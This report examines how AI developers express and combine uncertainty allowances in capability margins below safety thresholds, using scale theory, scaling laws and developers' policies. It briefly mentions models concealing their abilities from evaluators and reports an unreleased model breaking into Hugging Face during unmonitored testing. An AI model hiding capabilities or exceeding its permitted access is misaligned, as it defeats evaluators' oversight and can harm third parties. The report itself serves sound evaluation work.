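# Units for Adding and Comparing Uncertainty Allowances in AI Capability Margins

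## The four allowances and the units they come in

A capability margin is the gap an AI developer keeps between the ability a model shows in tests and a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer or a regulator would require stronger safeguards. Developers began writing thresholds into voluntary safety policies in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The thresholds usually concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A test result below a threshold is only partly reassuring, because the model may be stronger than the test showed, and it or its successor may become stronger before the next test.

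In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to judge such a gap for Claude Mythos 5.2. A developer reaches the relevant threshold, the one for AI research, when AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the model's system card (the document that reports its test results), dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended prospectus for investors, Anthropic announced that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold but expected enough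 growth to close the remaining gap.

OpenAI had faced a different version of the problem that summer. In August it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, and it slowed work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). By September 1, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet its Critical threshold because, given suitable tools, it can find unknown vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without human direction. OpenAI attributed the new conclusion to more evidence and additional evaluations. A gap can therefore close because testing improves, even if the model does not.

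### Four sources of uncertainty

The part of a margin that covers one source of uncertainty is an allowance. This report distinguishes four.

The growth allowance covers capability gained through further training or successor models before the next assessment. If a developer tests in January, plans to test again in July and expects to finish training a larger model in April, the January margin has to cover any capability the April model adds. The Mythos case is mostly about this allowance.

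The elicitation allowance covers ability the model already has but the evaluators failed to bring out. In the log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) gives an example from 2024: some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons step by step before answering, and best-of-N, where it makes several attempts and the best one counts. A model that conceals what it can do would also use up part of this allowance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

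The enhancement allowance covers what other people may add to a model after release through tools, fine-tuning, more computation at the time of use, or scaffolds (software that lets a model work in steps and call on tools). For example, a model may complete a task it failed in the laboratory once a customer connects it to a search engine and a code interpreter. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), regards any one-time round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes that line and objects that a danger test should find an upper bound. The objection is fair, and the margin is meant to address it. Evaluators measure a lower bound, then use the allowances to try to estimate an upper one.

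The last allowance, the noise allowance, covers random error in the measurement. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%, so it could easily have scored several points higher on another set of 100 equally hard questions.

Whether a gain counts as elicitation or enhancement depends more on timing than on technique. If a good scaffold existed on the day of the test and the evaluators did not use it, the missing ability belongs to elicitation, whereas the gain from a scaffold invented three months later belongs to enhancement. A developer that uses the same list of techniques to estimate the two allowances separately can count the same gain twice.

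### Why they arrive in different units

Each allowance is usually expressed in the unit of the work that produces it. Developers schedule assessments by the calendar and plan training runs by computing power, so the growth allowance is in months or in multiples of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Evaluators discover poor elicitation by rerunning a test with better prompts and seeing the score rise, so that allowance is in benchmark points. Researchers comparing enhancements as different as a search tool and a fine-tuning run often use compute-equivalent gain, the multiple of training compute that would have improved performance as much. Noise is expressed as a confidence interval around the test result, in the test's own unit.

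Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer treats a score of 80% on a test as the sign of a dangerous model, and its own model scores 60%. The margin is 20 points. Better prompting on a sample of the questions adds 6 points, and the confidence interval extends 10 points upward. If those two allowances simply add, which is not obvious, 4 points are left. The next assessment is six months away. In a worked illustration in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective compute grows ninefold in a year, which comes to threefold in six months. Outside developers might also build tools equivalent to another fivefold increase in compute. The developer can't tell whether these increases fit within the remaining 4 points because it hasn't measured how scores on this test change with compute.

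### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

One official text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), requires a margin by name. The Code is a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models was published on July 10, 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

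Under the Code, a developer that signs it defines tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities. The tiers have to be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer then decides whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". Measure 4.1, in the official English text that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has two requirements for that margin. It must "be appropriate for the systemic risk", and it must take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas:

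- the sources of risk, with "capability improvements after the time of assessment" as the example;
- the assessments, with under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments as examples;
- the effectiveness of safeguards, which people may circumvent, deactivate or subvert.

The first area covers both growth and enhancement, since a model can improve in either way after its assessment. The second explicitly names elicitation. Random error is not named, though a developer that honestly reviewed the accuracy of its past assessments would find it. The third area matches none of the four allowances, because it concerns the safeguards around a model and not the model's distance from a threshold.

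Measure 4.1 doesn't specify a unit, and the provisions around it use different ones. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and they may give this estimate in calendar time as a range of dates or a probability distribution. They must also run lighter tests at trigger points, which the Code suggests defining by "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". The AI Act itself uses a training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations to presume which models fall under these duties. Measure 7.2 requires signatories to report "details of the safety margins incorporated" to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. If one company reported its margin in benchmark points and another in months, both might comply, but the AI Office would be unable to tell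 which margin was wider.

### Units in developers' own policies

Anthropic has mixed units since its first policy in September 2023. That version used calendar time to schedule evaluations (every three months), a multiple for its "6x scaling buffer", and hours of human work for an autonomy benchmark ("tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours").

The buffer came closest to a numerical margin, but it proved hard to establish. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied instead on empirical observations and rough predictions. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

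Anthropic also lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation. The longer interval requires an allowance for three more months of growth, but it reduces the allowance for under-elicitation by however many points hurried evaluators would have missed. This may well have been a good trade, but Anthropic had no common unit for comparing the months with the points.

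An Anthropic employee applied the same reasoning informally. Anthropic had stated that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team corrected this in a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, saying that there had been "significant under-elicitation" but that the distance to the thresholds was large enough to absorb it. That argument is sensible when the distance is huge, but it gets harder to make as models approach the thresholds, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave no unit for measuring the distance. As late as May 2025, the policy allowed deployment when capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

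The policies are more specific about when to test again. The table lists the triggers that METR quoted in December 2025, except for the last row, which gives Anthropic's current rule as Anthropic states it.

| Policy | What prompts a new assessment | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | 4x or more in effective compute on risk-relevant tests, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods | Compute multiple; calendar time |
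| Naver | Every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold, with compute as a possible indicator | Calendar time; performance multiple |
| Microsoft | At least every six months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools | Calendar time |
| Magic | More than 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a coding test | Benchmark points |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" | None |
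| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A Risk Report every 3–6 months, plus a separate analysis when a newly released model is "significantly more capable" | Calendar time; none |

In its 2025 version, Anthropic said it measured fine-tuning and elicitation in calendar time because "we do not yet have a metric" that would estimate their effect more precisely. Months stood in for a compute multiple that nobody could calculate. Microsoft's rule also uses months for this kind of gain, so in practice two large developers express the enhancement allowance in calendar time, whatever unit researchers prefer.

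The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 drops the 4x trigger and gives no multiple for "significantly more capable". Effective compute still appears in a footnote on the AI research threshold, where Anthropic supposes that a year of ordinary progress brings three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold "effective scaleup". Progress at double the rate would fit two such years into one, so the yearly scaleup would be 81-fold (9 times 9) rather than 18-fold. The threshold applies when Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" the doubling, and the word "expect" explains how the company could declare it met in November based on future models. For this one risk, part of the growth allowance is now in the definition of the threshold instead of the margin.

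OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was still classifying Astra under the existing framework, which gives no number for how close to a threshold is too close.

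### The four candidate units

Four units are in wide enough use to be candidates for a common one.

An effective-compute multiple expresses the margin as a factor, such as 4x, by which training could scale up before a model reached the threshold. A related unit, pretraining loss, measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

A margin in benchmark points is a difference in test scores, like the 20 points in the example above. The margin can also be a difference on a capability index, which gives each model a single score estimated statistically from many benchmarks. One such index is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI.

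Task-horizon length is measured in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A margin in this unit might run from a model's horizon of two hours to a threshold of sixteen hours.

A margin in calendar time is the number of months until the developer expects one of its models to reach the threshold. The quarterly and six-monthly rules in the table use this unit, as do the forecasts that the EU Code requires.

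## What a unit needs before allowances can be added

Adding allowances, whether in points or months, gives a meaningful total only if equal steps represent equal amounts of capability everywhere on the scale and the effect of one allowance does not depend on the size of another. Any of the four candidate units can fail either condition.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gave the types of scale their usual names and classified them by how much someone can change the numbers without losing information. Temperature illustrates the three types that matter for margins.

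A person without a thermometer can rank four baths from coldest to hottest and number them 1 to 4, which gives an ordinal scale. The numbers 1, 5, 6 and 40 would record the same order, so the size of the gap between any two numbers has no meaning.

Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts of the thing measured. Warming from 20 to 30°C is the same rise as warming from 30 to 40°C, and in Fahrenheit both are rises of 18 degrees. Ratios change in the conversion because the zero point on each scale is a convention. The reading doubles between 10°C and 20°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50 and 68. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts from absolute zero, so 200 kelvins is twice 100 kelvins, and the ratio stays the same if the size of the unit changes.

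A margin is a difference, so an interval scale is enough to measure it. Stevens's example of an interval scale was calendar time. One period can be twice as long as another, but the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000 because the calendar's starting point is arbitrary.

Adding allowances requires more than an ordinal scale, because the sum assumes that a gain keeps its size when it moves to another part of the scale, and an ordinal scale doesn't support that assumption. Take the invented model from earlier, which scores 60% on a test where 80% is the sign of danger. Better prompting raises its score to 66%. The developer then adds a growth allowance to the 66%, although its researchers estimated the growth from 60%.

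The choice of scale can reverse a comparison. A gain from 50% to 60% on a test is larger in percentage points than a gain from 88% to 95%, by 10 to 7. But it is smaller in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Going from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, a difference of 0.41 in log-odds, while going from 88% to 95% raises them from 7.3 to 19, a difference of 0.95. Both scales rank models in the same order, because log-odds rise whenever the percentage does. But a developer that wanted to know which of two such allowances used up more of its margin would reach opposite conclusions on the two scales from the same test results.

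Percentages also have both a floor and a ceiling, so they fit none of Stevens's scale types, as Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) point out in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. Adding a 10-point allowance to a model's score of 95% gives 105%, which is above the maximum possible score. Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no ceiling, but that doesn't make them the correct measure of capability.

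Allowances expressed as multiples must be converted to logarithms before they can be added. Suppose growth is worth 4 times the training compute and later tools are worth another 3 times. Together they are worth 12 times, not 7. In doublings, 4x is 2 and 3x is about 1.58, and their sum of 3.58 doublings is 12x. A developer with a tenfold margin that added 4 and 3 would get 7 and think it had room to spare, when the allowances had already used up the margin. Stevens held that only ratio scales properly allow logarithms, and compute is on a ratio scale because it has a true zero. This does not establish whether each doubling brings the same amount of capability.

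### When one allowance changes another

Write C(g, e) for a model's capability after growth g and enhancement e, so that C(0, 0) is the model as tested. The two allowances add if

C(g, e) − C(0, 0) = [C(g, 0) − C(0, 0)] + [C(0, e) − C(0, 0)].

In words, new tools have to be worth as much to the larger model as they are to the present one.

Here is a case where that fails, again with invented numbers. The present model scores 40% and the threshold is 60%. A larger training run alone would raise the score to 50%, and a search tool alone would raise it to 46%. Adding the two gains predicts a score of 56%, which is below the threshold. But the present model often searches for the wrong thing and the larger model doesn't, so the larger model with the tool scores 65%. Evaluators who studied growth and tools separately would miss the extra 9 points, which belong to neither allowance. Interactions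 can also make the combined gain smaller than the sum. If better prompting and fine-tuning both correct the same tendency to give up early, using both may help little more than using one, and adding their allowances would be too cautious.

Some interactions come from the scale rather than the model. Suppose growth alone raises a score from 50% to 73%, a tool alone does the same, and the two together raise it to 88%. Adding the gains in percentage points would give 96%, so the tool seems to help less after growth. In log-odds, each gain is 1 and the combined gain is 2, so the gains add exactly. Statisticians have transformed data to make effects additive for decades. The underlying theory is additive conjoint measurement. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) summarize its main condition in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*: two factors can share a scale if they have independent additive effects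 on a third variable, or on some order-preserving transformation of it. Here the factors are growth and enhancement, and the third variable is the test score. If the condition holds across a wide enough range of both factors, the transformed score is an interval scale, so a unit in which the allowances add also has equal steps, at least for this purpose.

Other interactions remain under every order-preserving transformation of the scores. If a tool lowers a small model's score and raises a large one's, no such transformation can make its effect the same for both. Subtler failures to add take more data to detect. With only four results (neither change, each alone, both together), evaluators can always find a scale on which the effects add, as long as each change helps. The double cancellation test uses nine results, from three model sizes combined with three toolsets. Suppose size A with toolset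 2 beats size B with toolset 1, and size B with toolset 3 beats size C with toolset 2. If the effects add on any scale, then size A with toolset 3 must beat size C with toolset 1. The test depends only on the order of the results, so evaluators can run it before they choose a unit.

### Expected shifts and random errors

The allowances for growth, elicitation and enhancement are mostly expected shifts. Each raises the best estimate of the model's capability, and shifts add directly. Random error, by contrast, may have made the measured capability too high or too low, and two independent errors are rarely both extreme in the same direction. Independent random errors therefore combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

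In the example of the model at 60%, better prompting added 6 points and the confidence interval extended 10 points upward. The 6 points are a shift, so they count in full. But the developer estimated the shift from a sample of questions, so it has its own error, say 4 points either way. The total is then 6 + √(10² + 4²) = 16.8 points, whereas simple addition gives 6 + 10 + 4 = 20. If the margin is 20 points, the first total leaves about 3 points and the second leaves none.

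The square-root rule assumes that the errors are independent. If the evaluators estimate the prompting gain from the same questions that produced the score, one unusual batch of questions can distort both numbers, and errors that always move together add directly. The rule also doesn't cover errors that are not random. A model that hides its ability lowers its score on every batch, so asking more questions will not average out the error.

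### Lewis's case against a scale of AI capability

All of this assumes a scale with equal steps, which may not exist. Gregory Lewis makes this argument in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 post written under contract with the research group Forethought. Lewis starts from two popular graphs of AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen roughly linearly, while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis thinks these are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability.

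The argument concerns two steps, one from a measurement (a test result) to the measurand (the ability behind it), and one from the measurand to whatever people care about. For a cyber threshold, the chain might run from a score on hacking exercises, to skill at hacking, to the damage an attacker could do with the model. Both steps preserve order fairly well, since a higher score probably means more skill and more skill probably means more damage. They preserve distances only if both relationships are nearly as tight as a physical law. Lewis compares sprinting and football. A 100-meter time is very nearly equivalent to speed, so a person who takes 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. Speed also helps a footballer, but footballing ability does not rise in proportion to it.

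An earlier post, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, shows how the link between score and ability can fail in FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points might reflect a general improvement in mathematics, or one new skill that helped solve 60 similar problems. The link between ability and consequences can also fail. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which may be useless until it is almost perfect, with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs, which could be transformative even if it usually fails. A gain of ten points near the bottom of the scale would therefore add a great deal of value to the scientific system but none to the autopilot.

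Psychologists have argued about this for decades, and Lewis credits Joel Michell with the original challenge. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, separated the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of building procedures to measure it. He thought psychometrics, the science of mental testing, had neglected the scientific task while building the instruments. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, partly blamed Stevens, whose definition of measurement as assigning numerals according to rules was so broad that psychologists could call almost any scoring procedure measurement. In *Thorndike's Credo*, Michell uses the term "the psychometrician's fallacy" for the belief that whatever people can put in order must also be quantitative.

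The dispute applies directly to AI because capability indices like Epoch's use item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychometricians also use. These models treat the chance of a correct answer as a function of a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Borsboom and Mellenbergh defended them against an earlier version of the charge, writing that researchers do test the models against data and reject the ones that fit badly. They conceded that no such test isolates the assumption that ability is quantitative, but argued that scientists in every field test hypotheses in groups. Michell replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that the charge concerned psychometricians, not their models.

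Michell later made the more damaging point that test makers usually discard questions that fit their model badly, and can make almost any model fit if they try hard enough. An AI developer that chose its unit because four test results happened to add up in it would be open to the same objection. Michell also suggested that psychometricians could easily avoid the criticism by admitting that they were assuming the attribute to be quantitative and that someone would eventually have to check. A developer could easily include a similar statement next to its margin.

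### Whether one decision needs the true scale

Some commenters on the LessWrong copy of Lewis's post were less pessimistic. One cited a correlation of 0.85 between the Epoch index and METR's time horizons as partial validation of both. Lewis accepted this as evidence that some models are generally more capable than others, but the correlation doesn't establish how far apart they are. Two measures can rank models in nearly the same order and still give different relative gaps between them, as points and log-odds do.

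Statistics offers a better reply, which predates the AI debate. Velleman and Wilkinson argue that scale type depends on the question someone asks of the data. Their example is a raffle at a conference reception, where the organizers handed out tickets numbered from 1 at the door and ticket 126 won. The number was only a label for awarding the prize, but one guest looked around and remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. That guest was correctly treating the same number as a count on a ratio scale. Velleman and Wilkinson also quote Louis Guttman, who thought analysts needed a "loss function", a statement of how serious each kind of error would be, rather than permission for a calculation. Stevens himself was less strict than some of his followers. He conceded that averages of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results, and his final test of a scale was which changes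 to its numbers would leave it still usable for its purpose.

On this view, a margin needs a scale that gives the right answer about whether the model could cross the threshold before the next assessment, even if it isn't the true scale of capability. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post said that engineers handle such problems by listing the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, building a model that predicts one from the other, and rechecking it continually. The commenter added that even temperature has no single right scale for every purpose, because cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Lewis is closer to this view than the post's title suggests. In the post, Lewis recommends breaking broad questions into specific ones, and in the LessWrong discussion, Lewis suggested asking for the "transfer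 function" between a measurement and whatever one is interested in.

The reply mostly succeeds for the question of whether a model crosses a threshold, because that question is about order. If evaluators could build next year's model today, with the best prompting and tools, they would only have to check whether it scored above 80%, and any order-preserving scale would give the same answer. They need equal steps only because they take a shortcut, estimating each gain separately and then adding the gains. If the model starts at 60%, as before, and two enhancements are worth 12 and 9 points on their own, adding the gains in points predicts a score of 81%, above the threshold, while adding them in log-odds predicts 79%, just below it. Evaluators can choose between these predictions without a theory of intelligence by applying several pairs of enhancements together, with enough questions to tell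 the predictions apart, and seeing which unit comes closer.

Linking ability to harm also becomes more manageable, because a developer has to do it only once, when deciding that danger begins at 80%, and not for every point below. Lewis accepts setting a threshold and extrapolating a trend up to it, but says that the threshold is then the only link between the trend and what people care about, and that it is convenient to leave that link unexamined.

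Lewis's objection still applies near the threshold. The developer has a margin to calculate only because no model has scored that high yet, so a unit that predicted combined gains well between 40% and 60% may fail between 70% and 80%. The statistician John Tukey, whom Velleman and Wilkinson cite, defended imperfect scales by arguing that small calibration errors don't justify throwing away information about distances. That defense is good when the errors are small, but switching between points and log-odds can change which of two gains is larger.

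It also counts against any claim about how much safety a given margin provides. Suppose an attack takes ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. Raising the model's success rate per step from 50% to 60% raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds from 0.1% to 0.6%, while raising it from 88% to 95% raises that chance from 28% to 60%. For a fraudster who makes a hundred attempts and profits from each success, the gain from 50% to 60% is more dangerous, because it produces ten more successes while the other produces seven. Log-odds therefore rank the two gains correctly for the ten-step attack and percentage points rank them correctly for the fraud, so a developer with thresholds for both may need a different unit for each.

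## Effective-compute multiples and pretraining loss

Effective compute comes closer than the other candidate units to meeting the conditions for addition, because developers can add the logarithms of its multiples. The adjustment for better algorithms is the hard part, because researchers have to estimate it and their estimates vary widely.

### Building the unit

Physical training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the usual kind of language model, it is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

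Two runs of the same size can produce very different models, because one may have a better architecture, better training settings or cleaner data. To measure the difference, researchers choose an older training method as the reference and ask how much compute it would need to match the new model. If the new method took 10^25 FLOP and the reference method would have needed 3 × 10^25, the new method has an algorithmic efficiency of 3. Effective compute is the product

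E = A × C,

where C is physical compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. In this example E is 3 × 10^25, although the hardware performed only a third as many operations. Anthropic's ninefold yearly increase was a product of this kind.

The reference run is nearly always hypothetical. Nobody would pay to train an old-fashioned model at today's scale just to measure a new one against it, so researchers extrapolate from curves fitted to existing runs. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year, with a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. Over the six months between two assessments, the central estimate implies a gain of 1.7x, and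 the ends of the interval imply 8x and 1.2x. Anthropic's former trigger for a new assessment, a fourfold increase in effective compute, lies inside that range, so algorithmic progress alone might or might not have reached it.

The answer also depends on how performance is measured. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data had the same effect as 12.0 times the compute, and better recipes the same effect as 3.7 times. If those gains multiply, the total is 44x over six years, or about 1.9x a year, well below the 2.8x from the older data. Patel and Han could not compare their models by how well each predicted a fixed text, because the models had learned from different text, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Their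 largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

Physical compute has become a poor guide to capability, although using it alone would avoid these estimates. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed, partly in an article by its chief science officer, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Laws in California and New York use that figure to define the largest models. A margin in raw FLOP would therefore show little growth at a company whose models were improving quickly, because most of the growth would be in A, the factor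 that has to be estimated.

### How scaling laws connect compute to loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. To calculate pretraining loss, researchers take text the model has not seen and check the probability it gave to each actual next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 50% after the first three words, the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or 0.69. At 25%, the loss would be 1.39. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average loss over all tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that average. OpenAI's GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904 on a sample of the company's own code. This gives a perplexity of 2.47, which means its uncertainty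 about the next token is about the same as in a choice between two and a half equally likely options.

Loss falls predictably as training compute rises. The fitted curves, known as scaling laws, usually have the form

L = L∞ + k × E^(−α).

L is the loss and E is effective compute. L∞ is a floor that no amount of training can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants k and α are fitted to actual training runs. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fits a related formula with separate terms for model size and quantity of data. Its exponents imply an α of about 0.15 when a developer balances size and data well, so each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the loss above the floor.

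Rearranging the formula converts a fall in loss from L1 to L2 into a multiple of effective compute:

E2 / E1 = ((L1 − L∞) / (L2 − L∞))^(1/α).

If the floor is 0.5 and α is 0.15, reducing loss from 0.9 to 0.8 takes 6.8 times the effective compute, and reducing it from 0.8 to 0.7 takes a further 15-fold increase. Equal reductions in loss therefore correspond to increasing multiples of effective compute, so the two units can't both be interval scales of the same ability. A developer that adds its allowances in loss will get a different answer from one that multiplies them in effective compute.

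### Putting enhancements in the same unit

Compute-equivalent gain puts the benefit of a search tool on this scale, even though the tool does not change how many operations went into training. Researchers measure how much the tool raises a test score, then estimate how much more training compute would have raised the score by the same amount without the tool.

If a family of models gains 10 points on a test with every tenfold increase in effective compute, it gains 7 points from a multiple of 10^0.7, or about 5. If one of these models scores 40% alone and 47% with a search tool, the tool's compute-equivalent gain on this test is about 5x.

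Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues introduced the method in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of published results for tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating training data. Most of the enhancements improved benchmark performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning, where needed, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The review included no new experiments, and its figures describe models of that period. Still, most of these enhancements would individually have used up a fourfold margin, and people outside the developer could have afforded many of them.

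The case for effective compute as a common unit depends on this conversion. Growth is already expressed as a multiple, and the same procedure converts the gains from better prompting or a new scaffold into multiples. The developer in the earlier example had 4 points left to cover threefold growth and tools worth another fivefold. If its test score also rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, the two together amount to 15x, or nearly 12 points, which is more than the 4 available. The unit also suits planning, because a developer knows roughly how large its next training run will be long before it has a model to test.

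Random error also converts to effective-compute multiples. A confidence interval that extends 10 points either way becomes a factor of ten either way. A developer with such a test could not distinguish a model from one trained with ten times as much effective compute.

### Where the multiples break down

Some enhancements have no compute equivalent. A model with a search engine can look up something that happened yesterday, which no amount of extra training on last year's text could have taught it. If the test contains enough such questions, the compute-equivalent gain is infinite. A milder and common problem is that the enhanced model scores higher than any existing unenhanced model, so researchers have to extend the curve of score against compute beyond their data to find the equivalent.

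The gain from inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task, depends on how much of it the user applies. Suppose a model scores 40% with one attempt at each problem and 55% when it makes a hundred attempts and submits the best. If the score rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, the extra attempts raise it as much as training with about 32 times the compute would. A user who could run only ten attempts would gain less, and one who could run ten thousand might gain more. The developer therefore can't state one multiple for the model without also stating how much inference compute its users will have, including the users the developer is worried about.

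A similar difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, the second main stage of training, in which a model practices tasks such as coding problems and receives rewards for success. Developers can count the operations this takes, but the scaling laws describe operations used to predict text. An operation used for practice may improve capability much more or much less, and adding the two counts would hide any difference.

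Algorithmic gains can also change with scale. The factor A is a single number only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. If the new method has a larger exponent, its loss falls faster as compute rises. Setting the two scaling laws equal then gives an efficiency that grows in proportion to C^(α′/α − 1), where α′ is the new exponent. If α′ is 20% larger than α, the efficiency grows about 16-fold between 10^19 and 10^25 FLOP. A gain of 3.7x in an experiment the size of Patel and Han's would then become nearly 60x in a large run.

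In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found evidence that gains in algorithmic efficiency depend heavily on the scale of compute. Others had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the individual innovations they tested at small scale accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. In *Updates from METR report*, which discusses whether AI could speed up its own development, Davidson (2026) notes that algorithmic progress might be much slower if developers stopped increasing the scale of training, because they would no longer benefit from algorithms that work only at new scales. A growth allowance that multiplies a compute forecast by an algorithm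 forecast therefore assumes an independence that may not exist.

Lastly, a method can reduce the compute needed to reach existing performance without making higher performance possible. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. If the small model matches an older system with a hundredth of the training compute, distillation is 100 times as efficient as the old method by the definition above. But a developer that multiplied the compute of its next frontier run by 100 would greatly overestimate its effective compute, since the frontier model has no larger model to learn from. A growth allowance should count only methods that help the most capable model, but estimates based on the falling compute needed to reach an old benchmark score also include methods that don't. These estimates probably also overstate efficiency because later models are more likely to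 have seen the benchmark's questions in training.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

Loss avoids some of these problems because a developer can measure it directly, without a hypothetical reference run. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it as a measure for the whole industry in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. It gives OpenAI's own losses, which AI companies normally keep secret, and proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

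Loss is attractive for this purpose because it summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do when models answer nearly every question correctly. It might also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they could check part of a growth allowance while the model is unfinished.

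Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's released model GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on the company's code, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. The unreleased model is therefore 0.032 to 0.052 away from the values Pachocki gives. This distance is in effect a margin stated in loss, although it is measured to a region of unknown abilities and not to a defined threshold.

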